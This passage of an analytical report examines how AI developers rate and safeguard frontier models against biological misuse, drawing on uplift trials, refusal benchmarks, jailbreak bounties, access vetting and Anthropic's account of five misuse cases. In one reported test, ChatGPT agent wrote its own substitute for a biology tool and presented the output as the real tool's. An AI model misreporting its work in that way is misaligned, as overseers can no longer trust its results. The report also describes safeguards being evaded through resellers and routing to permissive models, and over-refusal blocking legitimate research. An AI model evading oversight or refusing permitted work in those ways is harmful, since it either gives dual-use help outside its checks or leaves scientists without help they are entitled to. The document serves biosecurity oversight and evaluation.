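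However, this makes the classification less informative. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 protections for every model of similar or greater general ability, which it judges by automated test scores. It reserves the expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need the protections. For example, it did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6. This approach is cautious and saves money, but as a result the public knows least about novice uplift from the strongest models.

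### ChatGPT agent and the disputed rating of GPT-5

OpenAI made its own precautionary decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. It said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements, each of which looked minor in isolation, could together take a model past it. If OpenAI had compared each model only with the previous one, it might never have seen a reason to act.

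The test results were mixed. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It did no better than o3 on hard virology questions where searching did not help. Experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, found no significant uplift in designing new threats. On one task, the agent failed to install a biological design tool, wrote its own replacement and presented the output as the real tool's.

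SecureBio's testers also had trouble measuring the product itself. Partway through testing, the agent apparently switched from long chains of searches and reasoning to answering after a single short step. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. These low scores are poor evidence that the finished product is safe, which supports OpenAI's caution.

OpenAI lowered its internal risk rating for GPT-5 in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release, according to The Decoder's summary of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. The Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the model as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The summary includes no reply from OpenAI on this point, and no information about what evidence the company used or whether any safeguards changed.

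A company can have good reasons to lower a precautionary rating. New tests might show that the rating was too cautious, and a rating that could only rise would soon mean little. But a company could also lower a rating because of commercial pressure, and the change would look the same from outside. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to see the evidence behind the old and new ratings, including what changed between them.

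### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

The randomised trial that Chan and colleagues reviewed is the most direct test so far of whether novices can turn written advice into laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026 as *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*. From June to August 2025, they split 153 novices into two groups, one with access to AI models and the other with only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together represented the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers chose their main measure in advance.

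That measure was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group (roughly four people and five, respectively). Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant, although the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Participants with AI also seemed more likely to get through the intermediate steps.

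Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers decided on the analysis after seeing the data.

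The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, since so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The result is consistent with Anthropic's planning trial, in which people using a model from the same period wrote much better plans, because a model can improve someone's planning without much improving their lab work.

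Hong and colleagues' results can't show what novices could do with the models of 2026. These models score higher on knowledge tests and can manage longer tasks, so they might guide a beginner more effectively, but the beginner might still run into the same practical obstacles. Virology test scores can't resolve this uncertainty, because the trial showed how poorly such scores predict laboratory success. The participants were beginners, so the results also provide little evidence about whether a model can help experts make something new.

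### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By June 2026, that question about experts had become the difficult one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, as are their successors. Anthropic placed the model at CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, without much deliberation, saying it would do so "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic had to weigh the model's strong results against its serious weaknesses.

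| Test | What it examined | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Knowledge of virology, with images | 56%, against an expert average of 22.1% |
| Two long virology tasks | Planning a complex process from start to finish | 0.77 and 0.91, against a benchmark of 0.80 |
| DNA screening test | Designing DNA that suppliers' checks would miss | Some success for 2 of 10 pathogens, below the lower level of concern |
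| RNA prediction and design | Working with unfamiliar biological data, compared with 57 skilled people | Above the 90th percentile in prediction and the 75th in design |
| Virus shell prediction | Judging which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble | Highest median score of the models compared |
| Crop disease exercise | Whether general biologists with the model could match specialists | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
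| Catastrophic scenario trial | Planning by five teams of three | Moderate to high uplift at most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |

Even the automated results in the table need interpretation. Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor on one of the long virology tasks because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not treat the lower score as a real loss of ability.

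The company considered the crop disease exercise its strongest evidence that the model might cross CB-2. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered disease of rice. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. The result suggests that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge, but only six teams took part, and all of them used Mythos 5. Without an unaided group for comparison, differences between individuals could explain much of the ranking.

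Experts who red-teamed the model called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it had done work that they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also identified weaknesses that, in Anthropic's judgement, kept it below CB-2. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and it favoured elaborate designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. It also carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory.

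Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold but did not cross it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It gave some weight to its experience that models do worse in real projects than in tests. Anthropic placed the model under the threshold despite being uncertain, although at CB-1, which covers known weapons, it counts uncertainty as a reason to treat a model as over the threshold.

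Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 in May also affected the outcome. The February version concerned uplift to well-resourced actors, which the company had judged Claude Opus 4.6 could not provide. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5 might well have met the February version, although that version also required a more destructive weapon.

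Anthropic restricted frontier biology research on Fable 5 even though it had placed the model below CB-2. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. This caution is more reassuring than the classification, but it also means that a model's formal status doesn't reliably show how worried the company is.

### The decisions that followed

Anthropic did not reach the same judgement about every new model. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop weapons, though it was uncertain about this. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. On 1 September it gave Claude Mythos 5.1 the same classification, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards for the public version. Anthropic also classifies Claude Opus 5.5, launched on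 22 September, as CB-1 but not CB-2.

In *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed that the model probably did not cross CB-2, but they thought the evidence was thin for such an important judgement. Most of it came from human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk, although it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers.

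The reviewers also questioned one of the automated tests, the RNA task. They estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, measured by cost. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget. The criticism is fair because the test is supposed to help rule out danger, and testers can make a model look safer by giving it too little time or computing power.

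OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and repeated the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI rates biological risk separately, so the cybersecurity rating does not establish Astra's rating in biology. That rating is most likely High, because OpenAI had already given High to the much weaker ChatGPT agent and has not rated any model Critical in biology.

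### Making the decisions checkable

In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Companies that follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. The standard includes a template for these reports. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues note in their own 2026 proposal that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues found no model report that met all of STREAM's criteria.

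Anthropic gives an expert average of 22.1% for its SecureBio virology test, while OpenAI gives an average human score of 40% for its set of 350 virology questions, also from SecureBio. From these scores alone, a reader can't tell whether the gap comes from the questions, the people or the marking, and so can't compare the companies' models. STREAM would expose such differences, but it would not define how much uplift is too much.

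*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) proposes settling what result would count as dangerous before the test begins. The paper, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its framework specifies who counts as a non-expert, which attacks the study covers and how large an improvement must be to exceed the threshold. In biology, a participant must have taken at least one relevant college course but can't have completed a degree in the subject.

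They tested the framework on an unnamed model before its release, with 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon. One group wrote attack plans using only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third wrote plans using the internet, then revised them with the model on a second day. Comparing the groups separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

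Uplift counted as material only if both kinds of help produced a statistically significant improvement on the same measure, equal to at least 10% of its scale. Biology did not meet this standard, but experts rated 19% of the model-assisted biology results as expert-level instruction, above the framework's separate 10% threshold for such results. Only radiological weapons showed material uplift, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before releasing it more widely.

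A rule fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result. But the rule also sets the burden of proof, and Gupta and colleagues require the study to demonstrate uplift. A study could miss a real effect because its sample was too small, or because the model helped people start plans but not revise them. Under a similarly strict reading of its own 2.8 threshold, Anthropic would have released Claude Opus 4 without the stronger protections.

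The biology result is also narrow. Participants played a lone attacker with $7,500, so it offers no assurance about a funded laboratory, and nobody tested whether the participants' plans would work in practice. Amazon staff helped choose the thresholds. They tested a model that they did not identify, so an outsider can reuse the method but can't check the conclusion against a particular product.

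## How well do the safeguards work?

Developers publish far more about what their models can do in biology than about how reliably their safeguards stop misuse. Some figures on safeguards come from the companies and others from outside groups that use their own test questions, and the results often conflict. The figures also cover safeguards with different aims, because companies have tried to block more as their models have improved.

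### From known weapons to most of biology

Anthropic's first biology classifiers were meant to keep novices away from known weapons. In 2025 the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" kinds of misuse, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Such a narrow filter hinders few scientists, but it also doesn't block most expert work.

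Anthropic decided that a narrow filter was no longer enough for Claude Fable 5. At the launch, it wrote that models this capable could give malicious actors help they would not find with a search engine, and warned that the much wider block would frustrate some users. A weaker Opus model answers the diverted questions, so biologists still get help, but not at Fable 5's level. AI researchers still objected as soon as the rerouting became known, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

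Anthropic defended the decision by saying that the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That is a fair argument for a temporary measure. The August update restored many everyday uses, such as explaining lab results, symptoms and coursework, and gave clinicians more help. But Anthropic still diverts a large fraction of questions on virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, which restricts the people who could do most with the model. It also does not recommend Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology or drug development.

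The 85% fall in diversions after that update means fewer interruptions for users, but it doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate, because letting more dangerous requests through could produce the same fall. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research questions, but it gave no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the update weakened protection.

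### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

The most detailed independent figures come from SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. Before release, SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's filters switched off. The model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. In a task about getting genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' checks, a version without trained refusals set a new high score, while the version OpenAI planned to launch refused.

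According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations on 26 June.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the test set that the prompts come from. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks: 249 on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 on dual-use research that a company might open to verified scientists. It should answer the other 144, which include harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones. SecureBio puts each prompt to a model ten times. If the company's filter does not block the request,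 three other AI models vote on whether the reply contains what the user asked for. An answer that includes warnings still counts as an answer.

A score of 66% is hard to interpret because the test mixes catastrophic and dual-use prompts. A model that refused every catastrophic prompt and answered every dual-use one would score about 63%, but so might a model that failed to refuse many of the catastrophic prompts. SecureBio's summary doesn't break down GPT-5.6 Sol's score by prompt type. OpenAI says it restricts some dual-use laboratory help for ordinary users, so a deliberately looser policy probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

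The test has other limits. Each prompt is a single question, whereas a real project would involve many. The score measures whether a model supplied the requested information, not whether the information was correct or would help anyone in a laboratory. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists non-English prompts and attempts to get around safeguards among the features yet to be added. A high score therefore shows that a model refuses plain requests in English.

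Scores also change after release. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, May | High-risk prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The most likely explanation is that companies adjusted the filters around their models. None of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model in May, but almost all of them did by July. Whatever the cause, a safeguard score in a system card may be out of date within weeks, and a user or regulator couldn't tell without another test.

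Only Claude models refused more than 90% of high-risk prompts, and they also refused more safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on high-risk prompts, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of safe prompts. Most of its mistakes involved questions near the boundary rather than ordinary biology. Some refusals of safe prompts may be hard to avoid at the highest refusal rates. Models with lower rates have room to refuse more high-risk prompts without refusing many more safe ones, since Gemini's refusal rate rose 28 percentage points on high-risk prompts with almost no change on safe ones.

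Even the four best models shared a weakness. More than 40% of each model's dangerous answers were about a single topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models in the study answered every prompt on that topic. An average score can hide a gap like this, which an attacker could exploit even if the model refused dangerous prompts on every other topic.

How good a score looks also depends on which models it is compared with. The developer of a model called Beam ran the same test itself and reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the model refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts. That was slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's result but ranked second among the 13 models in the comparison.

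### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, does not address the 66% figure in its section on safeguards, but it does report OpenAI's own scores, which are much higher. Without any outside filter, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts and 91.1% of dual-use ones. OpenAI called this a "slight safety regression" from GPT-5.5, which had scored 95.8% and 92.6%. In exchange, the new model was less likely to refuse harmless questions, answering 98.9% of them, up from 91.7%.

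OpenAI's scores do not directly contradict SecureBio's, because OpenAI wrote its own prompts and judged the answers by its own policy. The two organisations may disagree about which requests a model should refuse. But readers would think GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all dangerous requests if they saw only the system card, and that it answered a third of them if they saw only SecureBio's post. They could not resolve the difference without seeing the prompts, which both organisations have good reason to keep private.

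OpenAI also runs a monitor outside the model. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower model then decides whether to block the answer. Together they caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples in OpenAI's evaluation, which included difficult borderline cases from real use.

OpenAI says it worries less about one bad answer than about a long series of them, because an attacker would need help with many steps. If each request had a 34% chance of getting through and the results were independent, ten necessary requests would all succeed on the first try about once in 50,000 attempts. This estimate is optimistic because real attackers can rephrase and retry. SecureBio's results also suggest that refusals depend heavily on the topic, so an attacker working on a topic the safeguards miss might get no refusals. The need for repeated help is still a good reason to monitor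 accounts over time, since repeated attempts leave a record.

### When the tests disagree

The refusal rate on dangerous prompts doesn't show whether a model is careful or refuses almost any biology question. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in matched groups of three, with the same framing but different levels of biological risk. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless research questions ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6, according to the benchmark's results page.

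Tests of Kimi K2.6 also disagree with each other. Marshall and colleagues found that the model refused fewer than 30% of their high-risk prompts and answered nearly all the safe ones, almost the opposite of the result above. Differences in the prompts, or in how each group ran the model, might explain this. Until someone finds the cause, a score from one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another setting.

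Agentic work, in which a model carries out a research task over many steps, may be the hardest setting for safeguards. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this setting by mixing routine biology tasks with tasks that contained a hidden hazard. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused only 13% to 20% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the framing. LatchBio, which published the results with the researchers, treats these figures as preliminary because filters blocked many requests before the model could decide whether to refuse. It concluded that current safeguards are insufficient.

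The same post quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer and one of the researchers, describing his daily experience with frontier models as "one of frustration". So the models missed most of the hidden hazards while also hindering legitimate work. Better judgement would help with both problems, and some evidence suggests it is possible. LatchBio later tested xAI's Grok 4.6 and found that it detected malicious intent effectively and made no mistaken refusals, whereas other models in the comparison had refused harmless work such as designing cancer vaccines. This is one company's result on its own tasks.

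### Paying people to break the safeguards

These refusal scores don't measure resistance to a determined attacker. Companies test that by hiring specialists and offering rewards for successful attacks. They are most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many forbidden requests.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for such methods in GPT-5.6. But it measured their success on cybersecurity tasks, where the success rate of its best attack fell from 10% to zero after repairs, and it published no equivalent figure for biology. Four private testing organisations covered both fields, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards, and the universal jailbreaks OpenAI reports from that work were in cybersecurity.

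For biology, OpenAI relies partly on a bounty. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned a time-limited contest for GPT-5.5 into a continuing private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anyone accepted into the programme can earn the top reward by finding a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge, and OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

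A bounty brings in people who do not depend on the company for a salary, and it gives someone with a working method of bypassing the safeguards a reason to report it instead of using or selling it. Making the programme permanent also makes sense, given the evidence that safeguards change from month to month.

OpenAI has to restrict what participants in its bounty reveal, because publishing a working method would help attackers. But it could safely publish how many people took part, how many succeeded and how quickly it fixed the problem. Anthropic gave a little of this information in 2025, when a spokesperson told Time that its own bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak, which the company had fixed, and that the finder had received $25,000. Without such figures, outsiders can see what a company is willing to pay, but they can't tell whether a programme found nothing because the safeguards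 are strong or because few capable people applied.

### Ten thousand false alarms

A classifier can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because almost everyone who asks about biology has a legitimate reason. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 out of 10 million conversations about biology are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 legitimate conversations and 9 or 10 malicious ones.

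| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Legitimate | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,990 |

On average, the classifier flags 9 or 10 of the malicious conversations along with about 10,000 innocent ones, so a flagged conversation has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious. If a human reviewer needed ten minutes for each, reviewing them all would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a year for one full-time employee. That employee would probably start to skim because almost all of the conversations would be harmless.

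Raising the catch rate to 100% would add half a conversation to the true alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms. The workload therefore depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. OpenAI reports a catch rate of 94.8% for its biology monitor, close to the invented 95%, but gives no false-alarm rate alongside it, so nobody outside the company can repeat this calculation with real numbers.

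This is one reason to put a second automated check before any human review, as OpenAI does when it decides what to block. If that check cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, a reviewer would have to read about 100 innocent conversations and 9 malicious ones, a manageable two or three days' work. The improvement would be smaller in practice because both checks would tend to wrongly flag the same people: virologists, toxicologists and others whose ordinary work looks dangerous. Looking at a whole account helps clear a curious student who triggered one alarm, but it helps less with a virologist, who may trigger one every day.

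The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what it does after a conversation is flagged. A mistaken automatic block delays a legitimate user, and Anthropic could accept a very large number of these when it launched Fable 5. A human review takes staff time and lets a stranger read a private conversation. A report to the police could put an innocent scientist under investigation. In the invented example, a company that reported every flagged user would send the authorities about 10,000 innocent conversations along with the few that mattered.

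### How companies vet scientists

Trusted access addresses the false alarms by identifying the people most likely to trigger them. OpenAI's main programme of this kind covers GPT-Rosalind, which it launched in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States only.

On its *Request access* page, OpenAI requires an organisation to show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It also asks for a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. The organisation must limit access to people with an approved need and withdraw it promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form passes a government ID check and provides basic business information.

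OpenAI then approves access at one of two levels, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery level covers everyday work such as analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The Research level covers frontier biology, includes the newer, stronger GPT-6 Rosalind Research model and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than those who have passed this review. Neither level allows an organisation to give outsiders access through its own product.

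Scientists who want OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions can apply through another programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research. It replaced the special access programme in which OpenAI had admitted that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. Vetted organisations can get answers to certain dual-use questions, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

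OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 (*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The programme pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind on defensive tools, such as those for detecting outbreaks early. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI invites qualified applicants from any country and separately extends access to selected US government and allied partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). It argues that defenders should benefit from a powerful model before attackers do. This is sensible, although much defensive work is also dual-use. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, for example, plans to use the model partly to characterise emerging biological threats.

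Anthropic developed its access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August. Approved life scientists can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards than the public ones. These models include the newest Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

The published criteria favour large institutions. A pharmaceutical company already has a compliance office, security staff and someone to sign the forms, while a small start-up may have none of them. OpenAI offers a separate plan for academic laboratories at US universities, but a laboratory elsewhere needs a business agreement with the company before it can apply. OpenAI's access pages give no figures for how many applicants it has turned away or how many approved users have later lost access, so there is less public evidence about how well vetting works than about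 how well the classifiers work.

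## What have companies published about biological misuse of their models?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report published on 10 September 2026, includes five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The 154-page report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the report concerns other subjects, such as cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance and scams.

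Anthropic wrote that tests can show what a model can do, but not whether anyone would use it to develop a weapon. Until then, the public evidence of possible misuse had come from academics, governments, international organisations and journalists. AI companies had not taken part in the discussion, although they hold the records.

### The five cases

All five cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says that in every case the users got around its regional restrictions and it banned their accounts, but it gives a specific reason for the ban in only two cases.

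| Research | How Anthropic noticed it | What the classifier did | Help from Claude | Stated ground for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya: making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked a request in May 2026 | Blocked all exchanges about the grant application | None on the application; later, editing of research outputs | None specific to the case |
| Bird flu: how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease | Found in May 2026, method not given | Kept the work off stronger models, by Anthropic's account | Mostly clerical | None specific to the case |
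| Orthopoxviruses: genes that disable immune defences | Method not given; logins matched a banned network of accounts | Let the request through | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | None specific to the case |
| Venoms: a catalogue of toxins and a system for optimising them | Method not given | Largely let the work through | Helped build the catalogue and the design system | Evading regional restrictions |
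| Toxins: redesign by computer | Method not given | Largely let the work through | Helped with several projects and their progress reports | Violating the regional policy |

A user asked Claude for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger biological property. Anthropic accepted that such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but it was worried because the application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute. It investigated further even though its classifier had blocked all the requests.

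Anthropic found a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform used a zero data retention service, so Anthropic could not simply read back through its users' conversations. But the developers had also used Claude to build the platform, through accounts outside that service, and Anthropic apparently learned much of what it knows from those accounts. It found that the platform sent a competitor's model questions that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) noted in *Anthropic report* that the company did not name that model or say whether it answered.

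Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform again under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Claude wrote much of the code that directed biology questions to more permissive models. It also helped edit the chikungunya project's research outputs, which led Anthropic to infer that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

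Anthropic cites this case as evidence that its classifiers protect the subjects they were designed to cover, and they did so with the original application. But Claude later helped with the same project, which suggests that blocking one document did not keep the model out of the research. The bans seem to have mostly inconvenienced the operator rather than stopped them.

A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic avian influenza (bird flu). About half of the people with confirmed infections have died, but the virus does not yet spread efficiently between people. The researcher wanted to understand how the virus adapts to mammals and damages organs beyond the lungs and airways. This knowledge could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early if it emerges naturally, or help someone create one.

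The plan was at an early stage and included genetic engineering and animal experiments. Labels in the researcher's data suggested that the group had physical access to the virus. Claude helped with the scientific literature, planning, data analysis and writing. Anthropic judged that most of this help was clerical and that the uplift was limited.

The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, which had only Anthropic's ordinary protections, and switched to Haiku 4.5 after the company retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic says its classifiers forced the researcher to use these weak models. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't describe any failed attempts on stronger models, which would be direct evidence. The case also shows a drawback of exempting weaker models from stricter protections. A skilled user can still get weeks of help from them with routine work, which takes up much of a scientist's time.

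A user asked Claude to draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory that planned to work in high-containment facilities with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The applicants wanted to find viral genes that shut down part of the immune response, and to confirm that removing one made the virus less harmful to mice. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen another virus's ability to shut down that response.

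Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and fallback strategies for a user's virus research project. The classifier did not intervene because the project was dual-use and openly aimed at weakening the virus. The user was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. The reseller's account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic classified Opus 5 only in July 2026, so this must be one of the most recent cases.

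An experienced laboratory could have written the application without AI, so the model probably mostly sped up the work. The case is still more informative about current models than the bird flu case, because a model under Anthropic's stronger protections produced a complete research plan in an hour for a customer whose identity the company did not know at the time.

**Venoms and toxins.** The last two cases involved substances that do not spread from person to person. In one, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom components from several groups of animals, and then a system for optimising their properties. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But some of the components cause paralysis and derive from toxins that are export-controlled because they could be used as incapacitating agents. The researcher's outputs were part of a state-supported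 programme. Anthropic added that international compliance assessments of the researcher's location had raised concerns about this class of toxins and the related use of AI for weapons.

The other researcher used similar tools to redesign various toxins for a national research programme, again mostly in a medical context. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization prioritises because of its epidemic potential. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to describe these two vaguely.

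Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through, as designed, because it targets known weapons. The company concluded that frontier biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. Its cases partly support this, but vetting would also have had to deal with dual-use work, since the researchers in the bird flu and toxin cases seem to have belonged to genuine institutions and had plausible scientific aims.

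### Location was the only stated offence

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts used for venom and toxin research for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. It did not say that the research itself violated its policies. The same work done in a permitted country would not have broken the regional rule. Anthropic might still have banned the researcher on other grounds, but its disclosure does not establish that it would have.

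A regional rule is easier to enforce than a rule about biology because Anthropic only has to show where the user was, without deciding whether a painkiller project is a cover for something else. But if the location is the only offence, the ban reveals little about how dangerous Anthropic considered the work. Outsiders therefore can't use these two bans to learn which dual-use research the company prohibits.

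In an interview with the New York Times, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya research, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research. Volz reports that Anthropic chose caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences.

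### What the press got wrong

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN wire story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, presented all 35 as potentially concerning. The mistake is understandable because Anthropic uses the phrase "potentially concerning activity" in the sentence before it gives the number.

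The error reverses what the figure suggests. Anthropic was looking at institutions it already regarded as adversarial, and even there most of the research was unremarkable. As Gounder pointed out, the company did not say how many of the 35 worried it. It also gave no total for the accounts or messages it reviewed, so nobody can use the figure to estimate how common biological misuse is among Claude's users.

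CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* made a different mistake by reporting that, according to Anthropic, the five cases could not demonstrate that anyone would use the models' capabilities to develop weapons. Anthropic had written this about tests of its models, and it offered the cases to help fill that gap.

Some outlets treated the scientists' guilt as established. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described them as using the models "to create potential biological weapons". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* used similar language but left out the word "potential". Anthropic wrote that the work *could support* such weapons and said of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

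Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya application but let through most of the work on orthopoxviruses, venoms and toxins. In those cases, Anthropic banned the accounts after Claude had already helped, so the word "blocked" in several headlines is misleading. A ban stops a person from using one account, but they can still continue in the laboratory or turn to another model.

Gounder's otherwise careful summary misstates the aim of the orthopoxvirus application, saying that the applicant wanted to alter the viruses so that they could better evade immune defences. Anthropic describes the application as proposing to remove a gene that helps the virus evade those defences, to confirm that the virus became weaker. Anthropic was concerned that someone else could use the same knowledge to make the virus stronger.

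### Was any of this weapons research?

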